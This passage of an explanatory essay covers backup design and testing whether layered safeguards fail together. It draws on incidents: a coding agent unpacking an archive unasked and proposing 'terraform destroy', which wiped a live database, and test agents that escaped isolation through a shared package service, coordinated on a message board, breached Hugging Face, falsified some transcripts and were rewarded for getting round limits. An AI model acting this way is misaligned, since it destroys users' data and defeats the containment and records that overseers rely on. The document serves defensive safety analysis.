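- a fixed period in which nobody can delete the backup, including administrators
- a restore that someone has tried

*Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in 2024, covers most of this list. It is about criminals who destroy backups so that their victims can't recover. A coding agent has no such motive, but it can send the same requests if it has an administrator's token.

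One of the NCSC's strictest suggestions is that the backup service should refuse deletion requests from every customer account, including those used by backup programs. The owner decides in advance how long to keep each copy, and any exception goes through a separate channel agreed with the service. Because the service deletes old backups by age, the backup program's token only needs permission to add new ones.

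Replicas, which are copies of a database that update continuously, help when a machine breaks but don't meet these conditions. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, notes that a mistaken deletion reaches every replica, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. Exporting the database to a file protects against mistaken deletions too, but if the file and the database share a file system, one fault there can ruin both.

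### Recovery point and recovery time

A company should decide in advance how much recent data it can tolerate losing (its recovery point) and how long it can wait for a restore (its recovery time), and check that its backups can meet both limits. For example, if an online shop copies its database to a separate account every night and an agent deletes the database on Tuesday afternoon, restoring the latest copy won't recover changes made since that copy.

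| Time on Tuesday | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The nightly backup starts, and includes all orders up to this time |
| 02:40 | The backup finishes |
| 15:00 | The agent deletes the database |
| 15:20 | An engineer notices and stops the agent |
| 16:00 | The engineer reaches the colleague who has the backup login, and the restore starts |
| 18:00 | The restore finishes |
| 19:00 | Staff finish checking the data and reopen the shop |

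The shop loses 13 hours of orders, from 02:00 to 15:00. It is closed for four hours, but copying the data takes only two of them. If a second employee had the backup login, the shop could reopen up to 40 minutes earlier.

The loss would have been larger if the agent had deleted the database at 02:35 on Wednesday, while that night's backup was still running. The newest complete copy would have been from 02:00 on Tuesday, so the shop would have lost more than 24 hours of orders. The largest possible loss is the interval between backups plus the time a backup takes to finish, so a nightly backup can't guarantee a recovery point of 24 hours. Hourly backups would cut the largest loss to about 1 hour 40 minutes, but the shop would still be closed for four hours.

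### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 it lost a database holding two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata, described what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file, which it uses to determine what already exists.

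1. Grigorev was adding a second website to the Terraform setup that ran the course platform. Sharing the setup saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate.
2. The state file was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing, and at about 10 pm it started to create duplicates. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources and stopped it.
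3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the archive without his noticing, which replaced the state file with one that listed the live platform.
4. The agent proposed the command "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, because this would be simpler than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev found this logical and let it run.
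5. By about 11 pm, the live database, servers and network were gone, and Grigorev couldn't find any of the nightly snapshots.

Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for a yes, but the command ran with an option that skips this step, so Grigorev had accepted the idea without reviewing the list. He says in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he had also switched off Claude Code's permission prompts. A classifier that read only the command might not have helped, because "terraform destroy" looks the same whichever state file is in the folder.

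Grigorev hadn't known that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its automated backups. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* reference page warns of this and says that manual snapshots survive. AWS's *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018) announced an option to keep the automated backups. However, customers make this choice in the deletion request itself, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, so an agent that sends the request also decides whether the automated backups survive. Even with this option, the backups don't have deletion rules separate from the database's.

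Retained automated backups still expire at the end of their usual retention period, so AWS's *Retaining automated backups* advises customers to take a final snapshot as well.

At about midnight, Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. Support replied within 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. AWS made it available to him at about 10 pm the next day. He then rebuilt the database, in which one table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

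The last backup he knew of was from 2 am, 21 hours before the deletion. He writes that all the homework assignments were visible again, but doesn't say whether students had to resubmit work from those 21 hours.

### What each of his new safeguards is for

Grigorev started adding safeguards while he waited for AWS, and describes a few more in the interview.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it doesn't cover |
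|---|---|---|
| Backups in S3, Amazon's file storage, outside Terraform's control | AWS deleted the snapshots with the database | A login with full access to the same AWS account |
| Earlier versions of those backup files | Someone deletes or overwrites a backup | A login that can also delete the earlier versions |
| Nightly restore test | He had never fully tested a restore | Data that is readable but wrong |
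| Deletion protection in Terraform and in AWS | One command could delete the database | An agent that turns the protection off |
| State file in S3 | The only state file was on his old computer | Someone replacing it with the wrong file |
| Reviewing Terraform's plans and running the commands himself | Nobody reviewed what the destroy command would delete | His own mistakes |
| A separate Terraform project for the new website | A change to one site could affect the other | Test and live versions of the course platform that share a project |

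The backups in S3 are probably the most important addition, because they would survive another "terraform destroy". But Grigorev kept everything in one AWS account, since he works alone and didn't want the extra administration. The backups have separate storage and deletion rules but not fully separate credentials. An agent with an administrator's login could turn off the deletion protection, delete the database and empty the backup storage.

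Grigorev accepts this trade-off and says a larger team should separate its test and live accounts. Adding a second account only for backups would take less work and would close the largest remaining gap.

The restore test starts at about 3 am, an hour after AWS makes its automated backup. A small program creates a new database from the backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program counts the rows in one table to check that the database works, then stops the database so that Grigorev pays only for its storage. Finally, the system deletes the previous night's test copy.

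This test would catch an empty or unreadable backup. It also leaves a recent copy ready to start, which could cut recovery time from a day to well under an hour. But if an agent had deleted half the rows in the table, the count would still return a number and the test would pass. Comparing the count with the previous night's and checking the date of the newest record would catch more errors with little extra work. The date check would expose a three-month-old backup like the one at PocketOS.

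The nightly test restores the automated backup, which AWS normally deletes along with the database, but not the files in S3. Grigorev uses a script to rebuild the database from the S3 files for experiments on his own machine, so each experiment also tests this more independent backup, but a scheduled test would be more dependable.

### How GitLab's backups failed together

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had more backup methods than Grigorev, and most of them still failed. On 31 January 2017, an engineer who was trying to repair a replica deleted the main database's files by mistake. The engineer stopped after a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains what happened to each possible source of a restore:

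- The nightly exports didn't exist. The export program was for version 9.2 of the database software and GitLab ran 9.6, so every export failed. The program emailed a warning, but the receiving mail server rejected it because the message lacked the required authentication.
- GitLab had never turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because it assumed that its other backups were sufficient.
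- The replica was empty, because an engineer had cleared it as part of the repair.
- The snapshots that GitLab used to copy live data to its staging system did work. The regular one was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer had happened to make another about six hours before the deletion, for a test.

GitLab restored the newer snapshot and lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The restore took about 18 hours, mostly because staging used cheap, slow disks. The projects' code was in separate storage and survived.

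The failures had different immediate causes, but they weren't independent. Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing restores, so nobody discovered that the exports were missing. Trying to restore one would have revealed this at once. GitLab also hadn't turned on the disk snapshots, partly because it trusted the exports. This is close to Sagan's concern that people neglect one safeguard because they expect another to work.

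GitLab planned to take hourly snapshots, automate restore tests and appoint an owner for data durability. It also began monitoring its backups on a public dashboard. Before the incident, the absence of a failure email looked like success. Google recommends an alert that fires when the recovery process stops reporting success. Such an alert would also catch a program that crashes or never starts.

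In February 2011, Gmail lost more user data than its internal systems could restore. Google recovered the data from tape, which doesn't depend on the same storage software as Gmail's disks. Its staff had simulated such a restore many times, so they could estimate how long it would take, and they recovered more than 99% of the data within that time.

### UniSuper and the limits of a second location

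In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted one of the private clouds (sets of virtual machines and their data) used by UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google's staff had left a parameter blank when they set up the private cloud in early 2023. The system therefore gave it a one-year term and deleted it automatically when the term ended. Google normally warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper hadn't requested this one, so it received no warning.

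A joint statement published by UniSuper (2024) said that the fund had duplicates in two geographies and that the deletion removed both. It said backups held with another provider had reduced the data loss. According to Google's later report, however, the deleted private cloud covered two zones in one region, and UniSuper's backups in Google's own storage service survived in that same region. Google says these backups and third-party backup software were both instrumental in the recovery.

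UniSuper needed a copy of its data that the deletion couldn't reach, and a separate service at the same provider was enough. According to Google's report, the deletion affected neither UniSuper's Google account nor its other private clouds. This contradicts the claim in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) that, without a second provider, the fund would have lost all its data stored with Google.

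Keeping a backup with a second provider also protects against losing the whole account. On 20 May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. A customer whose database and only backup were both on Railway would presumably have lost access to both. The NCSC recommends agreeing a separate way to reach the backups in case every ordinary account becomes unavailable.

Even with good backups, UniSuper's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. The teams had to restore hundreds of virtual machines, along with applications and network and security settings. Grigorev rebuilt his much smaller set of servers fairly quickly while he waited for his data, because he had a written description of them in Terraform. A company should therefore keep such descriptions with its backups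 and include them in its restore tests.

### Copies that the customer didn't arrange

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered because their providers had kept copies of their data that they couldn't see. The providers kept these copies by design, but the customers hadn't planned on them. Neither customer could have said beforehand how old the copy would be, how long it would last, or whether the provider would agree to restore it.

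Customers can't rely much on the providers' statements about recovery. AWS's page on deleting a database says that recovery through its support team "might be possible" for up to six days, but its reference page says that the deleted automated backups "can't be recovered".

*Accidentally destroyed prod RDS via mis-configured Terraform* describes how another AWS customer lost a live database to a Terraform command that ran without confirmation. Automated backups were off, and the only manual snapshot was four months old. Forum users replied that AWS had no hidden copy to restore. Grigorev's automated backups were on, which may be why AWS still had a copy to give him.

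Railway is stricter. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request* (2026), shkumbin asked for data from a project deleted about two and a half months earlier. Railway's automated support account answered that the company keeps its internal copies for disasters on its own side and makes no exceptions for deletions by users. An employee confirmed that Railway couldn't restore a project more than two days after its deletion. In *Delete Databse Recovery*, jakesorkin asked for a lost database, and another employee replied that customers are responsible for their own backups.

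After two and a half months, shkumbin's data may no longer have existed. But the stated policy, taken literally, would also have ruled out the recovery of PocketOS's data, because a valid request made with the customer's token had deleted it.

A company that loses data should still contact its provider immediately, and the extra 10% Grigorev paid was worth it. But when planning its backups, a company should count the provider's copy as a safeguard only if the provider promises to keep one for a stated period and lets the company test a restore.

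### Damage that spreads into the backups

Even a fully independent backup can include the damage if it was made after the damage occurred. Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the hardest involved low-grade corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live.

On 6 February 2012, engineers at Google Music, an online music service, first ran a new version of a program that removed tracks users had deleted. A month later, a user reported that some tracks wouldn't play. The program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio files belonging to 21,000 users. Google found 436,223 of them on backup tapes and restored them within about a week. It had deleted the other 161,000 or so before copying them to tape. Most of these were shop-bought or promotional tracks that Google could replace, but it needed users' devices to upload the rest again.

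A company can also lose its good backups if it limits them by number. Suppose it keeps the 14 most recent copies and makes a new one before each change by an agent. If an agent corrupts the data and then tries 14 times to fix it, corrupted copies could replace every good one in an hour. The NCSC therefore advises keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number. It gives the example of keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year.

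With that schedule, a company that notices corruption after ten weeks has no good daily copy left, but still has a monthly copy from before the damage. That copy may be up to a month older than the corruption, so staff may have to reconstruct some changes from other records.

Earlier detection makes this work easier. Gmail checks its data for inconsistencies every day, and Google says these checks find bugs of this kind within 24 hours. The checks also use a significant share of Gmail's computing power, so a smaller company might check only the data where errors would do the most harm, for example by comparing orders with payments each day, as suggested earlier.

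### Objections to keeping backups for longer

A schedule like the NCSC's reduces storage costs. For a 500-gigabyte database, 30 daily and 12 monthly copies take up 21 terabytes, compared with 182.5 terabytes for a year of daily copies. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, the company pays $420 a month instead of $3,650. Backups that store only the changes since the last copy cost less, but a restore may depend on a long chain of files. Google warns that after three years of daily changes, a full restore would have to process over 1,000 files, any of which could fail.

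Long retention is hard to reconcile with privacy. If customers ask a company to erase their records, those records remain in any backup that nobody can delete. Each extra copy also increases the risk of a leak.

Google says that services commonly keep deleted data recoverable for 15 to 60 days. It found that people notice most hijacked accounts and data problems within 60 days, so the case for a longer delay before permanent deletion "may not be strong". Sixty days is a sensible default for personal data, but it doesn't cover the slow corruption that Google found hardest to repair. A company could keep full copies for 60 days and keep copies of order totals and stock records, without customers' names, for a year.

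Restoring an old backup can also bring back records that the company has since erased. The company therefore needs a separate list of erasure requests so that it can apply them again before the restored database goes live. The list should identify each record by number, because a list of names would keep some of the information that customers asked to have erased.

The company can also erase records from backups that nobody can change by encrypting each customer's records with a different key. Deleting a customer's key then makes that customer's records unreadable in every copy. The keys need the same protection from the agent as the backups do, because an agent that deleted all the keys would make every backup useless.

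## Testing whether safeguards fail independently

Encryption keys that every backup needs are one example of a shared dependency. A company can look for others in four steps:

1. List what each safeguard depends on, such as a credential, a supplier, a settings file, a model or a person.
2. Mark the entries that appear more than once.
3. In a copy of the system, switch off one safeguard at a time, plant a harmless fault, and check that the others still stop or repair it.
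4. Make each marked entry fail in turn, and see which safeguards fail with it.

The copy should contain invented records and no login for the live system. Otherwise the test could cause a real loss.

### A shop with five safeguards

Suppose a small online shop has five safeguards against permanently losing its orders if its coding agent deletes the database. For each one, the shop lists the credential that could disable it, as well as what it needs in order to work:

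| Safeguard | Credential that can disable it | Supplier | Settings | Model or person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Laptop password | Sandbox maker | Address list | None |
| Classifier | Login for the agent's settings | Agent's maker | Classifier rules | A different model from the agent's |
| Manager's approval | Manager's login | Chat service | Approval script | Manager |
| Delayed deletion | **Administrator token** | **Hosting firm** | Retention period | Owner, who reads the email |
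| Nightly backup | **Administrator token** | **Hosting firm** | Backup script | Developer, who runs restores |

Anyone with the administrator token can permanently erase deleted databases and remove the backups. The shop's release script keeps this token in a file.

An engineer makes a copy of the system with 1,000 fake orders and plants a command that deletes them. If the sandbox stopped the command, the other safeguards would not be tested, so the engineer records each block and then lets the command continue. A recovery control passes if the engineer can use it to restore all 1,000 orders.

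| What the engineer disables or leaks | Sandbox | Classifier | Approval | Delayed deletion | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Sandbox | Off | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Classifier | Held | Off | **Failed** | Held | Held |
| Approval | Held | Held | Off | Held | Held |
| Delayed deletion | Held | Held | Held | Off | Held |
| Backup | Held | Held | Held | Held | Off |
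| Administrator token, leaked to the agent | Held | Held | Held | **Failed** | **Failed** |

Switching off the classifier revealed a dependency that was not on the list. The program that ran the classifier also sent the approval requests, so the manager received none while it was off.

Switching off one safeguard at a time didn't show the engineer that the shared token was a problem, because turning off delayed deletion doesn't affect the backup. Both safeguards failed only when a script used the token as an agent might. A company that skips the fourth step could therefore get good results and still be vulnerable to a serious common-cause failure.

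Suppose delayed deletion and the backup each fail 10% of the time, independently, against an agent with an ordinary token. If one deletion in ten comes from an agent with the administrator token, both fail in (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 100%), or 10.9%, of cases. Moving the backup to another supplier, with a login the agent can't reach, reduces this to (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 10%), or 1.9%.

Each run should also include a harmless command that ought to succeed, because a broken copy can block everything and look safe, as Zhao found with Aegis OS. If a safeguard fails when the engineer disables something else, the safeguard depends on it. A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only one fault on one route. The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes a token, a supplier or a settings file.

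### How many trials a low miss rate needs

One planted fault provides very little information about a safeguard's miss rate, because even a safeguard that misses half of all harmful actions has an even chance of stopping it. A safeguard that misses a fraction p of harmful actions has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of stopping all n harmful actions in n independent trials.

With a miss rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A safeguard with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to stop them all. So if a company sees no misses in 300 independent trials, it can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. A single miss increases the number of trials it needs:

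| Miss rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The trials have to differ from each other. If a fixed rule judges the same command 300 times, it gives the same answer every time, so the company learns no more than it would from one trial. Similarly, a nightly restore test provides 300 trials in ten months, but they all test the same kind of restore. The commands should also resemble those that agents attempt in practice.

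Testing two safeguards together takes more work than testing each separately. If a classifier misses 10% of harmful commands, the company has to try about 3,000 of them to get 300 that reach the sandbox behind it.

Finding a strong dependency takes far fewer tests than proving a low miss rate. Suppose the sandbox misses 10% of all harmful commands, and the company tries it on 50 that the classifier missed. If the two safeguards fail independently, the sandbox should miss about five. It would miss ten or more only about 2.5% of the time, so 20 misses would leave little doubt that the safeguards share a weakness.

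### Agents that keep trying

Testing a safeguard on a fixed set of commands measures how often it misses a single attempt, but an agent may make many. If the safeguard misses 1% of attempts, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The set also becomes less informative as engineers fix the gaps it reveals, because the safeguard then does better on those commands than on new ones.

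*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that existing evaluations hadn't captured some of the failures OpenAI saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

The kind of task matters too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked.

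A more realistic test therefore gives the agent a task that it can't finish within its limits and lets it work for hours in the copy. Each complete run counts as one trial, so supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1% per run takes about 300 long runs without a failure. This is expensive, so a small company may have to accept a less precise estimate.

OpenAI's report recommends multiple independent controls because a group of agents would have to get past all of them "simultaneously". That reasoning seems too optimistic, since an agent can get past one control and leave notes that help another agent attempt the next. If agents share any storage, tests should include such notes, because without them each run will start with less information than a real agent might have.

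### The breach of Hugging Face

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the breach. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

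OpenAI had given the agents one internal service for installing software packages, and many of them used the same credential for it. Agents used the service to leave messages for each other, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. The barrier between the agents and the barrier between them and the internet therefore both failed because of this service.

OpenAI's report makes it possible to sort many of the safeguards by what happened to them:

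| Safeguard | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber tasks | Absent | OpenAI left them off to measure the models' full abilities |
| Product instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Absent | The test didn't include them |
| The later system for monitoring models' reasoning | Absent | OpenAI had focused such monitoring on internal coding work |
| Isolation between agents | Failed | Agents communicated through the package service |
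| Internet block | Failed | It stopped a direct attempt, but agents got around it through the package service |
| Alerts in June and early July | Effective at detection | The response didn't prevent the breach |
| Permissions on one Hugging Face credential | Effective | They stopped an agent from reading further secrets, although other agents gained wider access |
| Alert on 19 July | Effective, but late | It led OpenAI to stop the tests after the breach |

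The list relies mainly on OpenAI's own report, which Wijk and colleagues didn't see before publication. Their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or planned repairs.

The two reports also seem to differ on how far investigators can trust the records. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The reports may describe different records, but monitoring and later investigation could both fail if they rely on a record that an agent can falsify.

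### Investigating faults that a safeguard caught

OpenAI had warnings before the breach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the cyber evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, another alert led responders to discover that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable routes they knew of. They also removed the shared credential from new work. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through the package service again.

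The repairs dealt with the routes already found but left the barriers dependent on the same service. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

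A caught fault deserves investigation because the safeguards before the one that caught it have already failed. If the online shop has to restore its orders from the nightly backup, four other safeguards have failed to prevent or repair the loss. If each safeguard independently missed 10% of faults, all four would fail once in 10,000 attempts. One such recovery in the shop's first year would be much stronger evidence of a shared cause, or of miss rates well above 10%, than of bad luck.

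The investigator should establish which safeguards were on, which ones the action reached, and what each did. Any new dependency should go in the shop's table, and the engineer should repeat the test after repairing it. According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigations of AI incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes address the causes.

OpenAI responded more cautiously to the September escape through the address-lookup system. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

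### Several laboratories with one supplier

Meta disclosed in August 2026 that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. According to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), this happened because a misconfiguration by Irregular, the company helping Meta with the test, left internet access open. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

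Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The OpenAI case appears to be separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own research environment. Willison relays a report that Google confirmed that Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.

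In the Meta case, the internet block was absent, so the model didn't have to defeat it. Irregular said the incident wasn't a "sandbox escape". Paganini (2026), in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, reports that Irregular linked it to the same problem with its evaluation environment as before. Four laboratories with separate staff and models could therefore have similar accidents because they used the same supplier.

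A laboratory can check a supplier's internet block by trying to load a harmless page of its own from inside the test environment. If the page loads, the block isn't working. This check is most important when the laboratory has turned off other safeguards to measure what a model can do. The laboratory should run it before every test, since the supplier may change its settings between tests.

### What a safety case would have to show

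OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

OpenAI hopes that these documents will eventually become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers in other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

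The proposal covers three areas, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*:

- **Alignment training** should teach models to act as their developers intend. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating and penalise attempts to hack the test environment.
- **Containment** should stop models from escaping. Developers would have models from the training run attack the sandbox and every service it can reach, and then fix the gaps.
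- **Monitoring** should detect harmful actions during training, alert a person and pause the run automatically. Developers would store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of a model inside or outside the company. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A run would also pause if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The pause would help if the person on call was asleep, but it wouldn't have changed the decision on 27 June, when responders investigated the alert and let the evaluation continue.

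OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases and that it judges whether its protections are sufficient in combination (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the process). That is the right question, but answering it requires evidence about how the protections fail together:

| Pair of safeguards | How they could fail together | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
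| Alignment training and containment | A model earns rewards by getting around its limits, and learns to do it more often | Alignment tests on models trained before and after a containment gap |
| Alignment training and monitoring | Training teaches a model to leave its intentions out of the reasoning that monitors read | The monitor's miss rate on harmful actions with no warning in the reasoning |
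| Containment and monitoring | A model that escapes gains control of the monitor or its logs | Alerts that still arrive after testers take over the training cluster |

When OpenAI investigated the July breach, it found that in some cases models had earned rewards for getting around their limits, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. This supports the concern that a gap in containment can also weaken alignment, which leaves less protection than if the two had failed independently.

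OpenAI has reduced some of these dependencies. It proposes that automated graders shouldn't see a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't encourage the model to hide its intentions from monitors. Its stop control is built into the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to implement their own. The control can halt further output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

There is still little evidence that monitoring works when containment fails. In September, monitoring caught a real failure. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what had happened in July, and the recorded agents couldn't adapt to the new monitoring. Even if both cases count as fair trials, a monitor that misses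 three quarters of such failures would catch both about 6% of the time.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the research environment, so they can try routes that a fixed test set doesn't cover. A safety case should report how many different attempts the models made, how many got past containment, and how many of those the monitors caught. It should also explain why the results apply to the next model, which may be more capable or more persistent than any that has tested the safeguards.

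On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Common standards would make the evidence easier to compare. But if every developer also used the same outside tester, one mistake by that tester could affect all their safety cases, as Irregular's misconfiguration affected several laboratories.
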